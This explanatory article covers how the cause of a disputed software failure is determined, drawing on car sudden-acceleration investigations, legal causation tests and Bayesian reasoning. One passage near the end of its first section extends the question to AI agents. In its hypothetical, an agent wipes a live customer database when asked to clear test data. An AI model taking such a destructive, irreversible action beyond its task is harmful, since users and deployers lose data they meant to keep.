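# Was it the software or the user? How the cause of a disputed failure is established, from runaway cars to AI agents

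## What do a user and a maker disagree about when software is blamed?

When a machine that runs on software does harm, its user and its maker often disagree about the cause. The user says the machine acted on its own, and the maker says the user gave it the wrong command. The longest series of such disputes involves cars. Since the 1980s, drivers have reported sudden unintended acceleration, in which a car accelerates hard although the driver says they did not command it to. The driver says they were braking, while the maker blames pedal misapplication, which means the driver pressed the accelerator when they meant to press the brake, or pressed both. Engineers, courts and psychologists have developed several ways to decide between the two accounts, and the same kind of dispute now arises over AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

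The Audi 5000, a 1980s sedan, is a well-known early case. Many of its drivers reported that the brakes had failed during an incident, and some that the car seemed to speed up as they pressed the brake pedal. A 1989 report by Pollard and Sussman for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, concluded that drivers had confused the pedals. A dissenting paper, *NHTSAs 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* (2025), attributes the start of the acceleration to the idle stabilizer, which regulates engine speed when the driver's foot is off the accelerator. On this view, extra engine torque then made the brakes less effective, so the drivers described what happened correctly. Neither explanation requires anyone to be lying, and the two sides disagree about whether the driver's foot was on the accelerator or the brake.

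A more recent crash shows how much a driver's and a maker's accounts can overlap. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, failed to turn where its street ended and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on (Condon, 2026, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*). He also said that he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Tesla's head of AI replied on social media that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way, and still had it pressed after the crash (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, gave its preliminary findings in July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*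 (2026), the driver had engaged the software and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. These findings support both the driver's statement that the software was on and Tesla's statement that he pressed the accelerator, but a pedal reading can't show whether he pressed it on purpose, by mistake or while unconscious.

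### Cause, blame and payment

Arguments about a disputed crash tend to confuse three questions: what caused it, who was at fault, and who must pay. The cause is the set of conditions that produced the crash. Fault depends on conduct, so a driver who has an unforeseeable seizure may cause a crash without being to blame, while a maker may have written careless code that played no part in the crash. Who must pay depends on law, contracts and insurance. Some legal rules make a company pay for harm from its product even if it took every reasonable care, and insurers regularly pay for crashes they neither caused nor could have prevented.

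Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), US accident investigators at the NTSB determine "one or more probable causes" of an accident, but do not investigate to settle anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. News coverage is less strict about this distinction. The NTSB's July account of the Katy crash gave the pedal reading and left the probable cause undetermined, but The Next Web summarized it as a finding that the driver had caused the crash. Condon made a different claim, writing that it suggested the software "was not to blame". Transport Topics linked its own report to news of a lawsuit against Tesla, where payment is at stake. The NTSB also noted that the car's software belongs to a class of driver assistance in which the driver remains fully responsible for driving, but that responsibility does not establish what the software did in the seconds before impact.

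### When "software or user" is a false choice

The usual legal test of cause is the but-for test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, an act is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, but for the driver's foot on the accelerator, the car would have stayed in its parking space. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), a model jury instruction for employment discrimination cases, describes the test as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. It gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Both failures can be but-for causes, and neither has to be the main one.

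A contributing cause is one of several conditions without which the failure would not have happened, or would have been less likely. Worn brake pads are a contributing cause when they turn a near miss into a collision. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) describes a patient who takes a statin, a cholesterol drug, without trouble until they start drinking large amounts of grapefruit juice, and then develops muscle damage. The harm needs both the drug and the juice, yet the guide calls the statin "the causal agent". People do the same with machines when they call one necessary condition the cause. That choice may be sensible, but the but-for test doesn't determine it, because every necessary condition passes the test.

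In one hypothetical case, a car's software has a fault that keeps the engine pulling hard whenever both pedals are down, and the driver's shoe catches both pedals. The fault and the slip were both needed to keep the car from stopping, because the slip triggered the fault. In a second hypothetical case, a fault opens the throttle fully at the same instant as the driver floors the accelerator by mistake. Either event alone would have made the car accelerate.

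| Software fault | Pedal error | Crash, if it takes both | Crash, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In both stories, the bottom row shows what happened. The but-for test is to change one "yes" in that row to "no" and see whether the crash still happens. If the crash requires both the software fault and the user's slip, either change prevents it, so both are causes and the question "software or user?" has no correct one-word answer. If either is enough to cause the crash, neither change prevents it, so the test gives the absurd result that nothing caused it.

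Lawyers know the second problem from cases in which two fires join and burn down a house that either could have destroyed alone. Courts hold the person who set either fire responsible, even though neither fire passes the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one repair, the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. The software fault, a car in gear and a wall ahead make up one such set, and the pedal error with the same car and wall makes up another, so the fault and the error are both causes. But if one fire has already destroyed the house when the other arrives, only the earlier fire caused the loss. Likewise, a driver who hits the accelerator after the car has struck the wall did not cause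 the impact, so an investigator may need to order events to a fraction of a second.

The but-for test has another weakness in disputes about pedals, because the person applying it has to decide what the driver would have done instead. Suppose the engine was surging and the driver pressed the accelerator. Otherwise, the driver's foot might have been on the brake or resting on the floor, and the car might have stopped in one case but not the other. An expert who says that the crash "would not have happened but for the driver" has assumed one of these alternatives and should state which.

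### A fault that could, and a fault that did

Software disputes also depend on a distinction that courts developed mainly in cases about drugs and chemicals. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) defines general causation as whether an agent can cause a disease, and specific causation as whether it caused the disease in a particular person. Doll and Hill's studies in the 1950s found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. This is evidence that smoking can cause lung cancer, but it does not by itself establish what caused a particular smoker's cancer.

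For a machine, general causation means that a fault can produce this kind of failure. An engineer might show this by damaging a sensor on a test bench and seeing the throttle open. Specific causation means that the fault did produce this particular failure. Evidence for that would be that the sensor in the crashed car had the same damage and was sending a false signal when the car suddenly accelerated. A maker can accept the bench result and still deny that the fault caused the crash. A driver cannot establish specific causation if the fault could never have opened the throttle.

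### What each kind of evidence can establish

Testimony is usually the first evidence. Drivers can report what they intended, what they heard and felt, and how the car had behaved that week. They are much less reliable about which pedal they pressed without looking, because people who hit the wrong pedal often sincerely believe it was the brake.

Recordings can give pedal position and speed moment by moment, which no witness can, but they do not show the driver's reasons. If the suspect system made the recording, the fault under investigation may have corrupted it too, so investigators look for evidence that the fault could not have falsified. In Katy, the NTSB had security camera footage of the car's path and photographs of marks on the driveway, as well as data from the car. The footage supports the account of where the car went but does not show the driver's foot, and on that point the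 preliminary account cites only the car's own data. Other digital records have similar limits. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Computer Science* (2025) describes a contract dispute in which a file's stored creation date was almost a year later than the date the defendant had given for the document. This cast doubt on his story, but the guide warns that a computer's clock may be wrong and that users can change such dates.

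Physical traces such as tire marks, bent metal or a burnt connector are hard to fake and can be examined later. They are good evidence of speed, direction and mechanical breakage. A software error may leave no such trace. The program can malfunction, causing the car to crash, and then work normally after a restart.

One can find that sort of error by reading the code. Courts may allow a review of source code, the human-readable text of a program, when the parties disagree about what the software does. According to the National Academies guide, the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Toyota used such a review to argue that a defect in the electronic throttle control caused sudden acceleration. Electronic throttle control uses sensors and software instead of a cable to carry the pedal's command to the engine. Code can reveal a way the throttle might open without the driver's command, which bears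 on general causation, but whether that happened on a particular occasion is a separate question.

Complaint statistics describe a whole fleet. A model with five times the usual rate of complaints deserves an investigation, but the excess may come from its drivers, its pedal layout or a television report that prompted owners to write in. Green and colleagues stress that association is not causation, and that epidemiology cannot decide one person's case from group data, even though courts have found ways to use such data. Complaint counts are even weaker evidence, because owners choose whether to complain.

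Reproducing the fault is the most direct proof that it can happen. If engineers switch one condition on and off and the throttle responds each time, there is little doubt that the condition can cause the fault, but they still have to show that it existed in the crashed car. Failure to reproduce a fault is harder to interpret, because an error that needs a rare coincidence of events may not appear in a thousand hours of testing.

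### How far testimony should move an investigator

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to weigh a piece of evidence between two explanations. In its odds form it reads:

odds of a fault after the evidence = odds of a fault before it × (probability of the evidence if there was a fault ÷ probability of the evidence if there was a pedal mistake)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than the other does. Evidence that both predict about equally well has a ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds between them.

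A driver's sincere statement that they were braking hardly helps an investigator decide whether a software fault caused a crash, because a driver who pressed the wrong pedal nearly always believes the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investigator starts with a 20% probability of a software fault, or odds of 1 to 4. If the chance of hearing this statement is 0.95 after a real fault and 0.90 after a pedal mistake, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The statement raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.264 and the probability from 20% to about 21%.

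Suppose next that a shop's camera shows the car's brake lights were lit. Assume the chance of this is 0.90 after a real fault and 0.05 after a pedal mistake (not zero, because some drivers press both pedals). The ratio of these chances is 18. Multiplying the earlier odds of 0.264 by 18 gives odds of a fault of about 4.75, or a probability of 83%. If the lights had been dark, the odds of a fault would have fallen. The calculation assumes that a fault could not have lit the lights by itself, and that the cause was either a fault or a mistake, not both. If both may have contributed, the comparison needs to include that as a third possibility.

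### More than two parties

A dispute over a car usually has two sides, but one over an AI agent can involve four parties. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that carries out tasks through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending payments. The user gives the instruction. The deployer, often the user's employer or a company selling a service, sets the agent up and decides what it may access. The model maker trained the language model, and a tool supplier wrote the software through which it acts. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clear out the old test data" when the deployer has also given it access to the live customer database. The model picks the wrong database, and the tool deletes it without asking for confirmation. The data might have survived if any one of these things had been different, so each party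 can truthfully point to a but-for cause that belongs to somebody else. One company may fill several of the roles, as Amazon did when it blamed user error for an outage involving its own coding agent, Kiro.

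## How did investigators conclude that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal?

In the 15 years to 1989, NHTSA conducted more than 100 investigations of sudden acceleration, involving over 20 manufacturers, and at first treated them as unrelated. The Audi 5000 drew more scrutiny than any other car because its owners complained at an unusually high rate. CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on sudden acceleration in November 1986. Early in 1987 the Transportation Systems Center, a research body in the US Department of Transportation, began a detailed study of the Audi for NHTSA. That October the head of NHTSA asked the center to review the whole subject. *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989), often called the "Silver Book", presents the results.

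Pollard and Sussman studied ten cars, including two model years of the Audi 5000. They obtained circuit diagrams and program listings from the makers, interviewed about 20 owners by telephone, and convened a panel of eight outside experts. The panel included specialists in brakes, circuits and human factors, as well as Ray Magliozzi, a garage owner and a host of the radio show *Car Talk*. They defined the problem narrowly as high-power acceleration from a standstill or very low speed, with an apparent loss of braking. The acceleration typically began as the driver shifted out of Park.

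The investigators started with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can lead to a failure. A large rise in engine power had to come from a malfunction or from a foot on the accelerator. For the car to keep going after that, either the brakes had to fail or the driver had to brake too weakly or not at all. The investigators examined these branches one at a time.

### What could open the throttle?

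The throttle is the valve that lets air into the engine. Extra fuel without extra air floods an engine and stalls it, so a failure in the fuel computer could not make a car of that period surge at full power. The throttle had to be open. Pollard and Sussman looked for anything that could open it or have the same effect, and asked what a mechanic would find afterwards.

| Suspect | The most it could do | Evidence afterwards |
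|---|---|---|
| Sticking throttle or trapped pedal | Hold the throttle open after the driver had pressed the pedal | A frayed cable, broken spring or misplaced floor mat |
| Cruise control | Open the throttle, usually over a few seconds | Usually a lasting fault; in most newer designs, an invisible one needed two or more failures at once |
| Idle stabilizer in the Audi 5000 | Accelerate the car at under 0.3 g for less than two seconds | Possibly none, as the fault could come and go |
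| Transmission linkage in Audi 5000s before 1984 | Open the throttle when engineers deliberately induced several failures | Failed parts |
| Air leak into the engine | Add a little power | A sucking noise and rough idling |

Cruise control got the most attention because it was the only device, apart from the driver's foot, that could move the throttle to the wide-open position. The center ran Audi cruise-control units in a test chamber for several months, at temperatures from 0 to 150°F, with unstable power and a CB radio transmitting nearby. The units sometimes switched on their vacuum pump when they shouldn't have, but never for more than half a second, which was too short to open the throttle significantly. NHTSA's test center fired several hundred sparks, of up to 25,000 volts, around the engine compartment and dashboard of each test car, and no throttle opened. The controls were designed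 not to engage below a set speed, typically 25 to 35 mph, and to disengage when the driver braked. One unit, from an early-1980s Audi, could have opened the throttle after a single failure, though nobody had documented this happening. Complaint rates were about the same for cars with and without cruise control, which is hard to explain if cruise control was causing many of the incidents.

The idle stabilizer is harder to dismiss, because tests confirmed that some Audi units had an intermittent fault that raised the engine speed. Audi replaced them in a recall. A push of 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration of a falling object) is much weaker than the full-power surge that drivers described, but Pollard and Sussman thought it might startle a driver into hitting the wrong pedal, and they cited experiments in which this happened. NHTSA's test center put 32 ordinary drivers in an Audi 5000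 whose idle speed an experimenter could raise without warning. One of them pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, and the experimenter had to cut the engine. John Tomerlin, writing for *Road & Track*, tried a similar surprise on 130 people and saw two such errors. He then triggered a wide-open throttle on 169 people and saw one.

That makes four errors among 331 people, or roughly one in 80. Even at that low rate, a fault that startled many thousands of drivers would cause a fair number of crashes. In such a crash, the fault and the pedal error would both be but-for causes. The Silver Book concludes that the idle stabilizer could not have supplied the power by itself. It therefore doesn't clear the Audi of all involvement, although people often cite it as if it did.

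### Could the brakes have held the car?

Drivers said that the engine surged and that they were braking hard. NHTSA's test center checked whether both could be true. On a dry surface, a car with its brakes firmly applied did not move, even at full throttle. In other tests, the driver accelerated at full throttle for two seconds and then pressed the brake with 60 pounds of force. The 1984 Audi 5000 stopped in about 15 feet with the throttle still open and about 14 feet with it closed. A Chevrolet Camaro, which had more power and rear-wheel drive, took 82 feet with the throttle open and 22 feet with it closed.

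Braking was worse in reverse, where the Camaro needed 292 feet to stop from 30 mph with the throttle open and 54 feet with it closed. Three powerful rear-wheel-drive cars needed pedal forces of 175 to 200 pounds for their shortest stops in reverse, more than about half of women can apply. So a driver in one of these cars could brake correctly against an open throttle and sincerely report that the brakes had failed. This doesn't explain what opened the throttle. A real brake failure should leave physical evidence, and investigators found it in only a handful of the thousands of cars in NHTSA's files. Pollard and Sussman could not identify any relevant way for brakes to fail for a few seconds and then recover.

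Ronald Belt, who wrote the dissenting paper on the Audi, disputes this part of the argument. In *How Brakes Can Fail During a Sudden Acceleration Incident*, Belt (2024) points out that NHTSA tested brakes under simulated conditions and found them working after the incidents. He is right that a later inspection cannot by itself rule out a temporary failure. But he argues that extra engine torque made the Audi's brakes less effective, which fits badly with the stopping distances. A wide-open throttle produces far more torque than an idle stabilizer can, and it added only about a foot to the Audi's stop. For his explanation to hold, something else must also have weakened the brakes.

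### From "no fault found" to "wrong pedal"

For incidents with no sign of a sticking throttle or a cruise-control fault, Pollard and Sussman called it "the inescapable conclusion" that the driver had pressed the accelerator, either instead of the brake or along with it. This is proof by elimination, in which investigators list the possible causes and rule out all but one. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion can be wrong if the list omits a possible cause or the investigators wrongly ruled one out.

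Both risks are greatest with electronics. Pollard and Sussman assumed that a mechanical failure would leave evidence. They assumed that an intermittent electronic failure might leave none, but could be reproduced in a car or on a test bench. That is true only if the tests include whatever triggers the fault. According to NHTSA (2000), a petitioner later complained that the list was incomplete, arguing that the agency had neglected faults that bypass the cruise control's logic and had failed to consider Ford's data on 2,800 incidents from 1989 to 1992. NHTSA reviewed the material and denied the petition.

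The engineer Antony Anderson argues in *Frequency of sudden unintended acceleration incidents and alleged examples* that failing to find a physical fault does not prove that the operator was to blame. His example is the crash of a Royal Air Force Chinook helicopter on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland in 1994. The RAF found the pilots grossly negligent, but a parliamentary inquiry later heard evidence that the model's digital engine controls could speed up or slow down the engines by themselves. The British government withdrew the finding of negligence in 2011. Anderson goes too far in treating it as fairly conclusive that the engine controls caused the crash, since no inquiry established that. The case still supports his argument, because investigators had treated the lack of another explanation as proof against the pilots.

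Ruling out other causes was a fairly safe method for a car of the 1980s, because so few parts could move the throttle. Electronic throttle control, which was not on the 1989 list, made it less so. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) acknowledges that the agency still relied partly on the Silver Book's principles when it closed an investigation of Toyota's electronic throttles in 2004.

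The Silver Book's case did not rest on elimination alone, however. If drivers were hitting the wrong pedal, certain patterns should appear in the complaints, and Pollard and Sussman found several:

- Almost no incidents involved manual gearboxes, which make drivers place their feet carefully before the car can move.
- Complaints fell steeply as a car's mileage rose, as one would expect if drivers were getting used to the pedals. Faults from wear or corrosion should become more common with mileage.
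- After Audi replaced the transmission linkage that could in theory open the throttle, complaint rates did not fall.
- Complaint rates were about 60% lower for Audis with a shift lock, which keeps the car in Park until the driver presses the brake.

Some of these patterns have other possible explanations. A driver with a manual gearbox can disconnect a racing engine by pressing the clutch, so may never have an incident to report. A manufacturing defect can also appear early in a car's life. The shift-lock result is harder to reconcile with the drivers' account. If they had been pressing the brake when the car took off, a device that made them press it should have made little difference.

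### How a driver can press the wrong pedal and not know it

The psychologist Richard Schmidt offered an explanation in 1989, which Schmidt and Young (2010) restated in *Cars gone wild*. They distinguish between choosing the wrong action and carrying out the right action badly. A person who means to turn right but decides on a left turn has made an error of choice. Schmidt argued that start-up incidents are mostly errors of execution. The driver correctly decides to brake, but the foot lands on the accelerator because even practiced aiming movements vary a little each time. Drivers are unlikely to notice the error right after making it, because their intention was correct and going back over the decision reveals nothing wrong.

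Trying to stop the car then makes the error worse. The driver shifts into gear with a foot resting on what feels like the brake, and the car moves. The driver presses down to stop it, and the car speeds up. This looks like brake failure to the driver, who presses harder still, and within moments the throttle is wide open. A crash usually follows in a few seconds, which gives a panicking driver little chance to work out what is wrong.

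The same sequence explains why drivers' testimony is sincere. Pollard and Sussman listed several ways a sober, honest driver could remember braking. In some cars, pressing both pedals with one foot feels much like pressing the brake alone. An overloaded driver may assume that their foot moved as they intended, and so remember the intention instead of the movement. A driver with a head injury may lose the memory of the crash and fill the gap with what they normally do, which is brake. Pollard and Sussman also suggested that some people subconsciously alter a memory to protect themselves. Nobody had tested these hypotheses on the drivers in the complaint files.

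In *Elderly drivers with pedal errors during emergency braking do not lift their leg*, Fujita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) report that older drivers who made errors when braking suddenly did not lift the leg. They suggest that such errors may have more to do with declining control of movement than with declining thinking. This is compatible with Schmidt's account, though it concerns emergency braking and not start-up. Engineers are also studying whether a car could recognize the error itself. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* (2025) considers detecting it from how a driver presses the accelerator at various speeds, since existing systems work only from a standstill to creeping speed. If mistaken presses have a recognizable pattern, it could also help investigators, who can currently tell how far a pedal went down but not why.

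### What happened in five heavy vehicles

Experienced drivers also press the wrong pedal. The NTSB's *Pedal Misapplication in Heavy Vehicles* (2009) describes five accidents in which the driver reported a loss of braking or people on board saw the driver trying and failing to stop. Investigators found no evidence of brake failure in any of them. In Liberty, Missouri, in 2005, a school bus went through an intersection, killing two motorists and injuring 48 students. The driver told investigators that she had tried to brake and nothing happened, according to *Pedal misapplication caused fatal school bus crash in Liberty (Mo.) district, NTSB says* (2009). The NTSB named pedal misapplication as the probable cause. A civil jury later agreed, according to McMahon's *Jury points to pedal misapplication in Liberty bus crash* (2013).

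The NTSB also found that unfamiliarity with a bus contributed to the error in Falls Township, Pennsylvania, and may have contributed to the one in Nanuet, New York. That fits the Silver Book's finding about mileage. But five accidents chosen because they looked like pedal errors cannot show how common such errors are. The NTSB is also more careful in its detailed conclusions, where it says that the circumstances in Liberty were "consistent with" a pedal error. They might also have been consistent with a brake failure that left no trace. The NTSB asked for data recorders in such vehicles partly to supply the missing evidence.

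### Who makes the error, and where?

The largest counts come from North Carolina, where police reports include a written account of each crash. Schmidt and Young searched more than a million reports from 1979 to 1995 for words such as "pedal" and "foot", narrowed the results to about 20,000, and read those. They identified 3,740 crashes caused by pedal errors. Over 92% happened during driving rather than parking, and about 84% happened when the driver was neither hurried nor distracted. In roughly three-quarters of the crashes the foot slipped off the brake, and in the others the driver hit the wrong pedal.

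A separate search found only 39 incidents of the Silver Book type, in which a car took off after the driver put it in gear. None of these 39 drivers blamed themselves, and 24 said that the accelerator or throttle had malfunctioned. Schmidt and Young suggested that perhaps all unintended acceleration comes from pedal errors. Their data can't support that. The 3,740 crashes got into the sample because the report described a pedal error, often with the driver's admission, and the 39 because the driver described something else. The study shows that pedal errors are common in ordinary driving, but it had no means of detecting a vehicle fault in the disputed cases. (The paper lists a failure-analysis company, Exponent, among its affiliations, and declares no conflict of interest.)

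In Britain, Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues (2023) found a quite different pattern in where the errors occur. *Pedal Misapplication Study* identified 43 cases among in-depth crash investigations from 2012 to 2023, and about 49% of them began at start-up. Part of the difference is probably due to how the cases were found, since British investigators examined vehicles and scenes, while the North Carolina researchers relied on what officers wrote down. Older drivers, women and cars with automatic gearboxes appeared more often in the British sample, but 43 cases are too few to measure any of these effects precisely. NHTSA has put the US total at about 16,000 crashes a year, which Ekambaram and colleagues suspect is too low because drivers often say they pressed the correct pedal.

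According to the trade report *NHTSA Safety Advisory Targets "Pedal Error"*, drivers under 20 and over 65 are the most prone to pedal errors, and most errors happen at very low speeds, such as in parking. The second finding again differs from Schmidt and Young's finding about parking. The sources may be classifying the same events differently, since some of the "driving" crashes involved cars on their way to a parking space.

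The rate of pedal errors also varies a lot between similar cars. In *Driver Brake and Accelerator Controls and Pedal Misapplication Rates in North Carolina*, Collins, Evans and Hughes (2015) studied 1,430 incidents from 2004 to 2008, having excluded larger vehicles and doubtful cases from an initial 2,411. The Ford Crown Victoria had 8.7 pedal errors for every 100,000 cars registered for a year, while the nearly identical Mercury Grand Marquis had 20.2. Across 32 models, pedal layout and related measurements accounted for about 48% of the variation in rates, and adding the drivers' average age and height raised this to 94%. The 94% probably overstates how much these factors explain, because the researchers tried many combinations of variables on few models and had chosen 20 of the models for their very high or very low rates. Still, the gap between the two nearly identical cars shows that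 a high rate doesn't prove a defect, since the cars may simply attract different buyers.

### Why complaints rise after publicity

Unlike police reports, complaints to the government come mostly from people who believe that the car was at fault. Pollard and Sussman noted that drivers who realize they hit the wrong pedal usually have no reason to complain. News coverage can change what people believe, and complaints about the Audi 5000 peaked when network television was discussing it. Pollard and Sussman cited survey research in which people who thought a company had deliberately hidden a defect were twice as likely to complain as those who did not.

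Complaints about Toyotas two decades later show the effect in more detail. NHTSA searched 426,911 complaints about all makes, received between January 2000 and March 2010, and identified 3,054 about unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Of these, 71% arrived after Toyota announced a large recall in October 2009, and 43% arrived in February and March 2010, when Congress was holding hearings. Over the decade, people filed 64% of all complaints within a month of the incident. Of the unintended acceleration complaints filed in early 2010, only 42% came that soon, and about a quarter described incidents more than a year old.

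Reports of deaths followed the same pattern. In the ten years before the recall, NHTSA received 11 complaints about fatal Toyota incidents, involving 15 deaths. In the five months after it, NHTSA received 39 more, involving 45 deaths, but half of these incidents were over two years old, so the jump in complaints did not reflect a similar jump in crashes. The complaints could still have been valid, because publicity also prompts people with a real defect to come forward. NHTSA continued to use individual complaints to look for defects, but was wary of drawing conclusions from their number.

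### What a base rate cannot settle

A base rate is how often something happens across a group of cases. If nearly all crashes of a certain kind come from pedal errors, investigators can reasonably suspect a pedal error in the next one, but the driver can fairly reply that this crash may be an exception.

Bayes' rule takes both points into account. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 such crashes come from pedal errors and one from a fault. The odds of a fault in the next crash are 1 to 99. If a camera shows lit brake lights, and the likelihood ratio is 18 as in the earlier example, the odds rise to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. A pedal error is still much more likely, but a second, equally strong piece of independent evidence would raise the probability of a fault to about 77%. Investigators can use the base rate to judge how much evidence they need to conclude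 that there was a fault, but it is not a reason to stop looking for one.

The base rate may also be unreliable. If investigators classify every crash without a visible fault as a pedal error, they will count any fault that leaves no trace as a driver mistake. The resulting rate then makes the next driver look more likely to be at fault, which is circular. Startle experiments and crashes where the driver admits the error avoid this problem, but neither can show how many of the disputed crashes had the same cause.

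The conclusion also depends on which incidents investigators examine. NHTSA attributed most low-speed Toyota incidents to pedal errors, but thought floor mats had most likely trapped the accelerator in the few long, high-speed ones. After a fatal crash near San Diego in August 2009, investigators found badly overheated brakes and an accelerator pedal fused to a floor mat of the wrong size. Another customer, who had borrowed the car from the dealer three days earlier, had complained that the mat trapped the pedal.

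## What did the government inquiry into Toyota's electronic throttles find?

At congressional hearings in early 2010, several witnesses blamed an electronic fault for sudden acceleration in Toyotas, and some doubted that NHTSA had the expertise to find one. In March, NHTSA asked NASA's Engineering and Safety Center for help because its engineers had experience investigating accidents and complex systems. The two agencies published their results in February 2011. They confirmed two mechanical defects, which Toyota had already recalled cars to fix, and found an electronic fault that made a few cars jerk forward. They did not find an electronic cause for the strong accelerations described in most Camry complaints, although NASA's engineers identified two ways the electronics could cause them.

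The main technical account is NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). The engineers concentrated on the 2005 Toyota Camry, which shared parts with earlier and later versions. They had the design drawings and source code, met Toyota's engineers several times, and tested six cars that NHTSA had obtained from owners who had complained.

### From the pedal to the throttle

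Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle in the 2002 model year. Two sensors on the accelerator pedal send voltages to a computer called the engine control module. Its main processor calculates how far the throttle should open and drives a small motor, which turns the throttle valve against a pair of springs. Two more sensors measure the valve's position. A second processor monitors the first and can cut power to the motor. If it does, the springs return the valve to a position slightly more open than at idle.

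Other functions can open the throttle, but the software restricts them. Idle control can open it by at most 15 of its 84 degrees, and cruise control can accelerate the car at no more than 0.06 g. Only the pedal can hold the throttle wide open. The search for the cause of a powerful surge therefore narrowed to the pedal signals and the software that processes them.

NASA counted five fail-safe modes, which trade the danger of a runaway car against the danger of leaving a driver stranded in traffic:

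| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| One pedal sensor fails | The computer uses the other sensor, opens the throttle no more than about 15 degrees above idle, and closes it when the driver brakes |
| Both pedal sensors fail | The engine stays at idle |
| The throttle motor or a throttle sensor fails | The motor loses power, and the computer controls the engine through fuel and ignition |
| The pedal is up but the engine exceeds 2,500 rpm | The computer cuts the fuel until the engine slows |
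| A processor fails, or the throttle sticks and lets in too much air | The engine shuts off |

When the computer detects a fault, it usually stores a diagnostic trouble code that a mechanic can read later. The fuel cut gives some protection even against undetected faults, if at least one pedal sensor still shows that the driver's foot is off the pedal.

### Two ways past the defenses

A team of six reviewed 831 complaints about Camrys with electronic throttles, with at least three people reading each one. They estimated how far the throttle must have opened if the electronics were responsible. In 540 complaints, they estimated that it had opened more than 25 degrees above idle. With the throttle open that far, a driver who had used up the brakes' vacuum assist by pumping the pedal could have trouble slowing the car.

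NASA's engineers then drew a fault tree to find what could open the throttle that far without leaving a trouble code, and found two possibilities. In one, both pedal signals fail in a way that imitates a pressed pedal. In the other, the main processor's software opens the throttle by itself while running the fuel injection and ignition correctly and passing the second processor's checks.

The first possibility depends on which voltages the fault produces. With the pedal up, the two signals are normally at 0.8 and 1.6 volts, and they rise together as the driver presses. The computer accepts them as long as the gap between them stays between about 0.4 and 1.2 volts. A first signal of 3 volts or more normally means a wide-open throttle. If a fault pushes the first signal to 3.2 volts and the second to 5, the gap is 1.8 volts, so the computer stores a code and restricts the throttle. If the second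 signal goes to 4 volts instead, the gap is a normal 0.8 volts, and the throttle opens fully. The fuel cut does not help, because neither sensor shows that the pedal is up.

Engineers could create this condition on purpose by adding resistances of the right size. In one version, both signals short to the power supply. To affect all three types of pedal in the Camry, the short on the first signal must have a resistance of 36 to 200 ohms, and the short on the second must have about 34 ohms or less. The two shorts must also begin within half a second of each other and later disappear together, or the computer will store a code.

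NASA considered it more plausible for the faults to occur one after the other. Camrys up to 2006 sensed the pedal's position with sliding electrical contacts, and later ones used magnetic sensors. With the magnetic type, a first short between the two signals could go undetected, and a second short, to the power supply, could then open the throttle. David Gilbert of Southern Illinois University had demonstrated a similar sequence in the laboratory. This is good evidence of general causation, but it does not show that such pairs of faults occur in cars on the road.

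### Tin whiskers in a pedal sensor

One of the two faults did occur on the road. Engineers found a tin whisker connecting the two pedal signals, with a resistance of 248 ohms, inside the pedal assembly from a car whose owner had complained. Tin whiskers are hair-like metal crystals that sometimes grow from tin-plated surfaces and conduct electricity. The engineers also found whiskers in pedals that had not failed.

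The engineers reproduced this short in a 2005 Camry. If it appeared while the car was moving, the computer stored a code, turned on a warning light and restricted the throttle. After a restart, the restriction stayed in place if the driver pressed the accelerator quickly. If the driver pressed it slowly, the throttle did not respond at first, then jumped open by up to about 15 degrees. The driver could then open it all the way, and braking no longer closed it. If a mechanic cleared the code, it did not return. In every test, however, the throttle closed when the driver released the accelerator.

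NHTSA confirmed this kind of short in two of the 831 complaints and suspected it in two more. None of the four cases involved a crash, and all four owners got new pedals. A whisker between the signals explains why a car jerks, but cannot by itself explain why one surges while the driver's foot is off the accelerator.

The failed pedal also contained a second whisker, about as long as the first, growing from a 5-volt terminal next to one of the signal terminals. It had not touched anything, but if it had reached the signal terminal, and its resistance was in the right range, it might have caused the second fault. NASA acknowledged that a car still in use with one pedal-sensor fault might be vulnerable to another, whether or not its warning light was on.

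The later magnetic sensors were better protected against whiskers because one supplier's design shielded the contacts and another's kept the two signals physically apart. This makes the two-fault explanation less likely, because engineers had not found whiskers causing shorts in the sensors where a first fault could most easily go undetected.

### What the repair records imply

If pairs of faults were causing hundreds of surges, near misses should have been far more common. Most shorts would have the wrong resistance or timing to cause a surge, and these would leave fault codes. Many of the affected cars would then have gone to dealers for warranty repairs.

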